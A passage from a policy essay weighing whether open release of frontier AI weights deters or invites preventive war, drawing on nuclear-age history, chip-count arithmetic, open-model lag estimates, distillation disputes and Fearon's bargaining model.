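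Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a harsher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It added punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted all states to ban and destroy the weapons before arranging controls. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, describes the American offer as intrusive inspection in exchange for a "pinky promise" of later disarmament. The Americans had reason to be wary of Gromyko's proposal too, because they would have given up their bombs before anyone could check what Stalin was building. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that radical schemes for control could attract broad support, but in this case neither side would take the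 first risky step.

Bohr, Stimson and the panel all proposed bargains in which the United States would give up secrets or weapons. In return, the Soviet Union would accept limits and, in most versions, let others see what it was doing. A company that publishes weights gets no such commitments from a rival government, which can download the model and keep its own laboratories closed. Bohr's proposal is therefore weak support for open release and better support for mutual inspection of laboratories and data centres.

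Stimson's memorandum offers more support, because he thought the gesture itself would change how the other side behaved. He wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," but nobody tested this on Stalin. Stimson also had in mind a private approach from one government to another. Even if he was right, Moscow might not see a company publishing a model for everyone as a sign of American trust.

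### Theodore Hall's leak

Theodore Hall is a closer precedent because he gave the technology away without asking for anything in return. Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944* reports that in a 1997 statement written for a book, he said he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons "if there should be a postwar depression". He said he had planned only to tell the Soviets that the project existed, but according to the book, he also gave them the implosion principle, the method used to set off a plutonium bomb. Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* reproduces an account by his wife, Joan, who recalled his fear that a reactionary postwar America might use its monopoly to dictate to the world.

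Theodore Hall, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed information about the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union. His reasoning was close to the deterrence argument for open release, including the distrust of the leading state's own government. Gusterson (2023), an anthropologist who has studied nuclear weapons scientists, writes that Hall saw mutual deterrence as the only way forward, while Oppenheimer hoped for international control. Hall did not know that another physicist, Klaus Fuchs, was passing similar information. According to Gusterson, the details the two men provided are believed to have brought the first Soviet nuclear test forward by about two years.

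If that estimate is right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in about 1951 anyway, and Hall and Fuchs shortened the American monopoly from roughly six years to four. Any claim that they prevented or caused a war therefore depends on what two more years of monopoly would have changed. Hall suggested in 1997 that without the leak, the United States might have dropped the bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s.

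Soviet scientists felt safer once their country had the bomb. Gusterson asked a designer of the first Soviet bomb how he had felt about giving it to Stalin. The designer replied that after four years he could finally sleep, because his country was safe from the Americans. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, also defended his early work partly by arguing that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power. Both men were sincere, but people who feel protected by a weapon may also take more risks.

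### Proposals to use the monopoly

Many Americans thought their monopoly on the atomic bomb would keep the peace. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build it, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that a continued American lead would greatly increase the chances of preserving peace, but he did not say what would happen when the lead ended.

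From 1945 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the world needed a single authority with control of atomic weapons, and that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept it while only the West had the bomb. If the Soviets refused, he was prepared to threaten war, though he expected them to give in. In November 1948 newspapers reported that he had told an audience at Westminster School that the West must either fight Russia before it got the bomb or submit to it. Russell protested that he had not called for an immediate war, only for a clear readiness to use force. In a 1959 television interview he accepted that he had favoured the threat, and added that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

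This was a serious argument at the time, and it shows why a temporary lead can be dangerous. Russell believed that each year of waiting made the threat weaker and an eventual war worse. Hall would have replied that the Soviet Union needed a bomb because influential people in the West thought like this. But sharing the bomb's design in 1944 or 1945 would not have immediately removed the temptation to start a preventive war, because the Soviet Union would still have had to build the bomb.

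NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that American officials prepared for Truman in April 1950, considered preventive war and rejected it. It argued that an unprovoked attack would be repugnant to many Americans and was unlikely to work. Atomic bombing could badly damage the Soviet Union but probably would not make it surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The paper recommended a rapid military build-up instead, but allowed for the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

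The United States probably never had a decisive lead during its nuclear monopoly, so its restraint from 1945 to 1949 is weak evidence of what a state with such a lead would do. In mid-1948 it had only about fifty atomic bombs. Holloway describes a later study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which concluded that even the thousand or so bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union.

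### The Soviet bomb and the Korean War

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and ten months later North Korea invaded the South. Stalin had previously refused to back an invasion, but he approved one early in 1950. According to a Soviet account of his talks that April with North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, published by the historian Kathryn Weathersby, Stalin thought the Americans were less likely to intervene, partly because the Soviet Union now had the bomb. He also gave other reasons, especially the communist victory in China, and these may well have been enough. Still, the account is direct evidence that breaking a monopoly can embolden the side that was behind, which counts against the view that parity produces restraint.

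Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin did not expect war soon and was determined to show that the bomb could not intimidate him. Because Stalin took serious risks both before and after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, comparing one crisis with another cannot show which period was safer.

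Truman did not use atomic weapons in Korea, even after Chinese troops drove his army back in late 1950. Senator Brewster and Representative Bentsen had wanted to warn North Korea that it would face the bomb if it did not withdraw at once, according to a July 1950 newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists. Fear of the Soviet Union may have held Truman back, as Hall's defence would require. But his allies also objected, good targets were scarce, and the Americans wanted to save their bombs for a possible war in Europe. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft over Korea, and neither government publicised it. Both clearly wanted to avoid a wider war, though the Soviet Union had few bombs and poor means of delivering them to America. The two countries were so far from parity that Korea cannot be a fair test of its effects.

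The end of the American nuclear monopoly also made the arms race faster. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed to spying, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) says that the Fuchs revelations definitely influenced his second directive six weeks later, which ordered an all-out programme. A leak meant to make the two powers equal thus helped persuade the United States to seek a more powerful weapon. Stalin signed his own orders for a hydrogen bomb within a month of Truman's announcement. The loss of the monopoly also did not end talk of preventive war, and probably encouraged it for a while. In August 1950 the American Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned him.

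### Warhead locks and missile shields

Later American governments tried sharing a safeguard for nuclear weapons. By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear warheads with its allies in Europe, some of them under very light guard. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for them, which are locks that prevent anyone without the right code from using a warhead. That December the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, explained the principle in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about it, but kept the engineering secret.

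The American motive was self-interest, since an unauthorized Soviet missile launch would kill as many Americans as an authorized one. The public record of Moscow's reaction is thin. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it also had a strong political reason to keep its officers from acting alone, so the American hint may not have made much difference. Locks can also add risk, because a government that trusts them may disperse its weapons more widely or keep them on higher alert. Still, the United States lost almost nothing by the disclosure, which did not help anyone attack it.

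In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced research into a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. A working defence could have undermined deterrence by stopping Soviet retaliation. A few days later Reagan said that a future president could give the Soviets the same defence, to prove that neither side needed its missiles any longer. He repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985 and in a July 1986 letter that proposed a treaty on sharing the benefits.

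Gorbachev did not believe that Reagan would share his missile shield. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he pointed out that the Americans would not even sell his country oil equipment or dairy machinery, and said that sharing the shield would be a second American revolution. He wanted to confine research on the shield to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement, although they had come close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

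Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share a missile shield with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev had good reasons to discount it. The shield did not exist, and a later president would have had to hand it over. American officials also had reason to resist, since a rival with the plans could look for ways to defeat the shield. Publishing a model's weights avoids part of this problem, because the rival gets the model at once and no later president can take it back. The rival doesn't have to trust a promise about that model, but it would still have to trust the developer to publish the next one.

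### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Soviet Union learned how to make an atomic bomb years before it could build one. In October 1941 a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow, where officials did nothing with it. German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, suspected a trick. Even after the Soviets obtained a detailed American design, which they largely copied, they needed four more years to build a bomb. Holloway says they did not know in August 1945 where they would get their uranium. A hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved them about a year on their first experimental reactor. They later had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

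Running an AI model requires chips, as building a bomb requires fissile material, but a state that already has enough chips can run a downloaded model within hours. The industrial delay that gave everyone four years to adjust could largely disappear for such a state. That delay gave the Americans time to adapt, but it also gave people like Russell time to argue for threatening war. An open release shortens that dangerous interval, though only for the model released.

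Hall's information also went to a single government, which guarded it closely. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, hid the source of his intelligence even from many of his own scientists, some of whom credited him with remarkable intuition. The Soviet Union later shared nuclear technology with its ally China. In 1957 it promised China a sample bomb, but it broke the promise two years later as relations worsened. China still built a bomb before the two countries fought along their border in 1969. A government that shares technology this way can at least choose whom to help and stop when it changes its mind, though it may stop too late to keep the recipient from building a weapon.

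## What a rival power gains from downloaded weights

A state that downloads an AI model avoids much of the industrial delay that slowed Stalin's atomic bomb program, but it still has to do a good deal of work of its own before the model strengthens its armed forces.

### What turns a model into national power

A state needs roughly six things:

1. Weights. An open release transfers these completely.
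2. Chips to run many copies. A release transfers none.
3. Skill to adapt the model. Engineers have to train it further on military tasks and connect it to other software. Users of a published model share their methods, which helps a state that already has good engineers.
4. Military data, such as sonar recordings, intercepted messages and drone video. A release transfers none, because armed forces keep this data secret.
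5. Integration into forces. Commanders have to learn when to rely on the system, and it has to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. A release transfers none of this.
6. The ability to train a successor. A release transfers part of it.

The importance of integrating a technology into an army is easy to underrate. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, including some of the best. But Germany had put radios in most of its tanks and practised using the tanks together with aircraft and infantry, and it defeated France in six weeks. Two armies with the same AI model could differ at least as much in how well they use it.

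It is harder to judge how much the weights would help a rival train a successor. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted that foreign developers can learn about a model's design and training from its weights. Chinese laboratories had already trained their own models patterned on Meta's Llama. Weights are also useful for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Someone with the weights can see the probability the model assigned to every alternative word, while a paying customer usually sees only the words it produces. Nobody can cut off access to weights that have been downloaded, as a provider can with a customer's account.

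None of this supplies the engineers and experiments needed for the next model, but that could change if models start to do the research themselves. Chen (2026) reported in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that leading laboratories are pursuing systems that can improve themselves. A state that downloaded such a system would get some of the ability to build its successor, roughly in proportion to the state's supply of chips.

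### Equal weights and unequal chips

Suppose one copy of a model needs 8 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. A state with 1,000,000 accelerators can run 125,000 copies, and a state with 200,000 can run 25,000. The first state can run five times as many copies even though both have the same weights.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they are close to realistic. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives two hardware requirements for Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One widely used program for serving models requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run it, while a setup listed by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has 64 or more. With 64 chips per copy, the two states would run 15,625 and 3,125 copies, still a ratio of five to one. The law and policy journal Just Security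 cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to one. Most of those chips belong to companies and are being used to serve customers, so neither government could use its full share even in a war.

If, before the release, each copy of the weaker state's own model did half as much useful work as a copy of the leader's, the leader's advantage was the equivalent of 125,000 copies to 12,500, or ten to one. The release cuts that to five to one, or to 7.5 to one if the leader's armed forces keep a private model that is 50 percent more productive than the published one. In all these cases, the release narrows the capability gap but does not come close to removing it.

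Multiplying the number of copies of a model by their quality makes sense for bulk work, such as translating intercepted messages or searching satellite images, though a state that can already examine every image it collects gains little from five times as many copies. The calculation makes much less sense for a task that only has to succeed once. If no number of copies of the old model could break into a particular control system, and one copy of the new model can, the leader's extra 100,000 copies offer little protection.

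The chip gap is a poor defence against some cyberattacks, because almost any government could afford them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a test of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update. In the test, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

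### How far behind open models are

The best evidence on how long a head start a release gives a rival is the lag between closed models and open ones.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Because progress comes in jumps, a lag in months is a rough guide to how different two models are.

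The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considered this result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

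*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so stands to gain if open ones are seen as dangerous. But an outside estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives if anything a slightly longer lag, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

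*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figures. It measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

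The lag is about three to seven months, depending on what one measures. It could be longer, since American laboratories may have had models this good in private before they sold them. It could also be shorter, since Chinese laboratories may be holding back better models too.

Which country the open models come from matters as much as the lag. When Amazon published Ergo, two days before Raschka's comparison, China already had a model of its own that was about three months ahead. Ergo may have taught Chinese engineers something about design, but it can hardly have made China's armed forces more capable. If Anthropic had published its best model the same week, China would have gained perhaps three to seven months, so officials would be wrong to treat the two releases alike.

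### Distillation and theft

Even without a closed model's weights, a rival can learn some of what the model does by training its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models in this way. It said they had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, according to Fox News.

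In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the charge and named six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot had allegedly used 18 American models to train its own, and that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it. A congressional committee found that Chinese firms kept reaching American models through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after American companies tightened access, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

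It is less clear how much China gained. The agencies say Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, a claim that Mozilla's report on open models called "asserted, and unshown". The dates also give some reason for doubt. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and had to take it offline three days later for 18 days. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, Fable 5 had been on sale for about three weeks in all, which is not long to copy the best of a new model, though Moonshot could have kept training until it published the weights around the end of July. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude explains part of Kimi K3's quality but not nearly all of it.

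There is even less public evidence that states have stolen the weights of leading models. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking designs for AI chips and data centres, but not model weights. However, a competent intelligence service would not announce a theft, and the victim might never notice. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A board should probably assume that China could steal a given model if it tried hard enough, but not that it already has.

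Rivals can distil a model only if they have access to it. If a company sells its model worldwide, they can already learn a good deal from it, so publishing the weights would help them less than it seems. Publication would help them much more if the company offers the model only to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with its most dangerous cyber model in April 2026, because rivals then have little to distil.

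### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow its military use of AI. In 2024 the NTIA worried that open models would undercut those restrictions. A country that could download a model would not need to buy chips to train one, and it could spend the savings on applications, including military ones. It could also run the model on isolated networks, where the American developer could not see or stop its use. But the NTIA called the extra risk from open models to overall military research "unknown", and its report recommended monitoring the models rather than restricting them.

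The NTIA's worry made sense in 2024, when, as the agency noted, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. China now has the best open models, so the worry applies mainly to releases at or near the American frontier.

The best open models have also become much harder to run. The Llama model that the NTIA discussed could run on a handful of accelerators, and people mostly used it to answer one question at a time. A model on the scale of Kimi K3 needs at least one whole server, and people increasingly leave such models working for hours on a single task. Users who are short of chips have to settle for weaker models. In Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. The NTIA rather neglected the fact that chip controls therefore still restrain a rival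 after it has downloaded the weights.

Cheaper models can make up for part of a shortage of chips. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the attack, and advertised prices only roughly reflect how many chips a model uses. But a state with few chips might prefer a fairly good model that it can run seventy times as often.

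On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 offline, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The institute, a think tank that opposes most such restrictions, complains that this helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that the US government has a "kill switch". The government has no such switch for published weights, and American export rules generally exempt information that anyone can obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced closed weights, but the rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

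The chip controls have been unsteady. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which the US had previously kept from China, to approved Chinese customers. Such decisions may matter more than most model releases. In the earlier example, doubling the weaker state's accelerators to 400,000 would halve the leader's advantage, as the release did. But the extra chips would keep working for years, while a published model may be out of date within months.

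### What armed forces have done with open models

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had further trained an early version of Meta's Llama to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. They called the tool ChatBIT. Researchers at a state aircraft maker had used another version of Llama to work on electronic warfare. *The Impact of Decentralising AI on the US-China Arms Race*, from AI Safety Cape Town, notes that Meta's terms forbade military use but that Meta had practically no way to enforce them.

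This is good evidence that military researchers will use whatever they can download, but it does little to show that Llama made China's army stronger. ChatBIT's base model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), about one two-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. ChatBIT's makers trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. They claimed that it beat some other models but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone outside the laboratory used it.

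By 2025 the Chinese army was turning to Chinese models. Reuters found a dozen procurement notices from that year in which military bodies asked for DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state arms company, showed a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions autonomously. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that their DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not confirm that all these products existed, and the claimed speed does not show how good the assessments were.

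The Chinese army does not depend on DeepSeek's open release of its models, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and the government could have obtained the weights privately. Llama was therefore a stopgap for China until domestic models were good enough. If Meta had never published Llama, Chinese military researchers would probably have started a year or two later or used a worse model.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on commercial models in military intelligence and targeting, argues that the focus on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from the ways armies already use AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. These uses are less dramatic, but they more directly affect whether one great power expects to beat another.

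### Benchmark scores are not military strength

People on both sides of this argument tend to read AI benchmark rankings as if they measured military strength. When an open model ranks near the top, opponents of release conclude that China has caught up, while advocates conclude that open models have created a balance of power.

The scores are also an unreliable guide to what a model can do outside the test. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in mathematics, and that British testers found it far behind on cyber skills. A model trained partly on another model's answers can do well on familiar kinds of question and badly on others. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model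 for cyber work when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

Even an accurate score doesn't measure how well a model would perform against an enemy who responds. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. In a war, the other side would change its passwords, cut its cables and feed false data to any system it knew about. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's scale, 8% less than the best closed model's 368. But nobody can say whether an army using Kimi would be 1% or 30% weaker than one using the closed model without knowing what each army used its model for and on how many chips.

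### Which states gain most

A near-peer with its own laboratories gains least from a release, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. If an accelerator sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a realistic rate for a chip of that period, a state with 200,000 accelerators could finish the training run in about ten days. A state with 2,000 would need more than two and a half years, but it could immediately run 250 copies of a downloaded model, at eight accelerators each.

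The calculation leaves out experiments, failed runs, data and engineers, which are usually the harder part of building a model. A near-peer that downloads a better model than its own saves some of that work. But it would have done most of that work anyway, because it does not want to depend on a foreign company for the next model.

A single release is worth less to a rival as the rival's own models catch up. If American laboratories published the weights of each new model as soon as they had it, the gap in weights would stay close to zero, though the gaps in chips, data and integration would remain. Whether even a temporary narrowing makes war less tempting depends on what each side expects to happen next.

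The leading power's military can also gain from open models. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* suggested that open models could help the Pentagon buy AI competitively and run it securely. But the Pentagon can also make arrangements with the companies that build closed models, so open models add convenience more than they shift the balance of power.

Russia is a great power with a huge nuclear arsenal, but no Russian company is near the frontier in AI, and sanctions make advanced chips hard to get. Unlike China, it has years of recent combat data from Ukraine and an army that has learned to use drones in large numbers. Good weights are one of the things Russia is missing, so they may be worth more to it than to a state that also lacks such data and experience. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of other states with capable armies and no frontier laboratory.

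But Russia can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it gains almost nothing if an American company publishes a weaker model. If the company publishes the best model in the world, Russia gets a model several months ahead of what it could otherwise have had. To estimate the effect of a proposed release on China, an official should therefore compare the release with China's best model, published or not. For Russia and most other countries, the right comparison is with the best model anyone has already published.

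A lead of a few months can still matter if a state uses it to gain something lasting. For example, a Russian intelligence service that used a new model to break into European power grids might keep its hidden access long after everyone else had the same model.

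## Whether release removes the motive for preventive war

A state that expects to be weaker later may prefer a war now to the concessions it would have to make then. The claim that open release deters war relies heavily on this motive. If a release stops one power from pulling ahead, its rivals lose a reason to attack before they fall behind. Whether that works depends on why states fight when they could make a deal.

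### Why states that could bargain still fight

War destroys things that both sides would rather keep, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off. Fearon (1995) made this point in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with a simple bargaining model. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fighting harms A by cA and B by cB. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both states therefore prefer a division to war if it gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB.

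In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30 to war.

The two sides do not have to be equal for this to work. If war costs each side 0.1 and A has a 50% chance of winning, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A has an 80% chance, it runs from 0.7 to 0.9, which is just as wide. The weaker state gets a worse deal, but has no more reason to fight. An unequal balance of power is therefore not enough to explain a war, although people on both sides of the open-release debate often assume it is.

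Fearon measures the losses from war relative to what the states could win. A state that cares little about the dispute will consider even a small war's losses large, while a state that thinks its survival is at stake may accept enormous damage. Talk of superintelligence can therefore make the losses from war seem smaller by comparison, even if weapons stay the same, because it raises what leaders think they would lose by waiting.

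Fearon thought rational states might still fail to reach a deal for two main reasons. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. If both players in his example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Open release helps a little, but only by reducing uncertainty about the released model, which both sides can test.

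The other reason is a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer to war fails because the side growing stronger cannot commit to keeping it.

### How an expected loss of power causes war

In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had grown stronger. Fearon points out that this could worry the Germans even if they did not expect a Russian invasion, because a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, arguing that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

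Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in other conflicts, including disputes over territory that affects future strength, such as the one over Czechoslovakia in 1938. A state may refuse to give up a border fortress because doing so would weaken it in every later negotiation.

A simplified example shows how large a loss of power has to be to motivate preventive war. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 today and F = 9 over all later years. The declining state would win a war today with probability p1 and a later war with probability p2. A war would cost this state c and settle the dispute for good, so war now is worth p1(1 + F) − c to it.

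To avoid that war, the rising state can at most give up everything in dispute today, which is worth 1. Later it will concede only what it must to prevent a fight, which is p2F − c, or nothing if the declining state's threat to fight is no longer believable. The best peace the declining state can get is therefore worth 1 + max(0, p2F − c).

| Situation | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Value of best peace | Better choice |
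|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even balance, large fall | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | War |
| Even balance, small fall | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.64 | Peace |
| Even balance, large fall, costly war | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |
| Strong leader, loss of its lead | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | War |
| Strong leader, steady lead | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.7 | Peace |
| Weak state, steady weakness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | Peace |

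If the declining state has an even chance of winning today and expects it to fall to 10%, it does better by fighting, even though its rival has offered everything it can. If it expects its chance to fall only to 46%, peace is slightly better. The threshold is about 44%, so a fall of about six percentage points is enough to cause war. Such a small fall is enough because the example gives the future nine times the weight of the present and assumes that the rising state will take everything it can get later.

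Raising the cost of war from 0.5 to 3.5 does not change how large a fall makes preventive war worthwhile, because a higher cost also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later. Once the cost passes 4, preventive war is never worthwhile, however large the fall. If the future were worth 99 instead of 9, the cost would have to exceed 49 to rule out preventive war.

Two powers with secure nuclear forces could expect the damage from a war between them to outweigh almost anything they might win. While those forces remain secure, the powers have little motive for preventive war that open release could remove. Release matters much more if AI might make a disarming strike possible, or if leaders come to believe that a rival's AI would leave them defenseless.

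### Release as compensation

Fearon's article contains perhaps the best theoretical argument for open release, although he was writing about states in general. He noted that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. European powers in the eighteenth century had a similar practice called "compensation", in which the others expected to gain territory when one of them did. Russia, Prussia and Austria took land from Poland together in 1772 partly for this reason, and this kept the peace among them.

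A leading power that let its companies publish the weights of their best AI models would be offering its rivals compensation of this kind. Fearon requires that states can transfer the sources of power *reliably*, and published weights meet this requirement well because nobody can take them back. A promise to share the benefits of AI later would not meet it, because rivals would find it hard to believe that the leading power would keep the promise after growing stronger.

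A release removes the motive for preventive war only if it transfers enough capability. Suppose a state with an even chance of winning today expects a rival's AI to cut that chance to 10%, and a release would bring it back up to 30%. This reverses half the decline, but the state would still choose war, because war is worth 4.5 to it and peace only 3.2. Since a release doesn't reduce the rival's advantage in chips, data and military integration, it can make the balance of power more even and still leave the motive for war in place.

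Compensation can also fail because the giver fears how the recipient will use it. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns refused partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded. An American official asked to approve the release of a frontier model might similarly fear that China would use the weights to drive a harder bargain over Taiwan, and the United States could not take them back.

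According to Fearon, this trap can cause war only when the states cannot trade power in small pieces. Territory is sometimes divisible, and so is AI up to a point, since a developer can publish an older or weaker model. But a system that could suddenly do something decisive, such as locate every missile submarine, would be very hard to share gradually.

### When the leader expects to lose its lead

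A release can also give the strongest state a reason to attack, though advocates of release usually imagine a weaker state that fears being left behind. In the example, the leading state has an 80% chance of winning a war but learns that someone else's release will cut its chance to 50%. Going to war now is worth 7.5 to it, while peace is worth 5. Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union on much the same grounds.

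The leader is more sensitive to decline than a state with an even chance of winning. With an 80% chance, it would go to war to avoid a fall of little more than two points. It already expects to win most of what is in dispute, so its rival has little left to offer.

In practice, the leader would have to know about the release in advance. It could use the law to stop a release by one of its own companies, and it would put heavy pressure on an ally. A release by a company in a rival country would be harder to stop. Some developers give no notice, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks before it published the weights, which is hardly long enough to prepare for war against a nuclear power.

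Release would also leave the leader with less to attack. Before publication, it might try to destroy or corrupt the publisher's copies of the weights, but afterwards only the chips that run them would still be worth attacking. The leader could still use its military superiority to settle the dispute by war, without trying to destroy the new technology. It might have some time to do so, because the rival would gain strength slowly, needing months or years to build a downloaded model into its armed forces.

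A deliberate war over a single release still seems unlikely to me. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models how the spread of a new military technology affects the risk of war. It finds that if one side already has the technology, war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. Publishing a model's weights makes it certain that the rival will get them. But the shift in power from a single AI model is often modest and may last only until the next one appears. A standing policy of publishing every frontier model would cause a much more durable shift, so the leading state has more reason to resist the policy than any one release.

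Bas and Coe also found that when neither side has the technology yet, war is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it. This favours release, since two rivals who could both download a model on the same day would have less reason to fight over who gets it first. This argument applies best to two states that are both behind the leader and have similar numbers of chips.

### What each side can see

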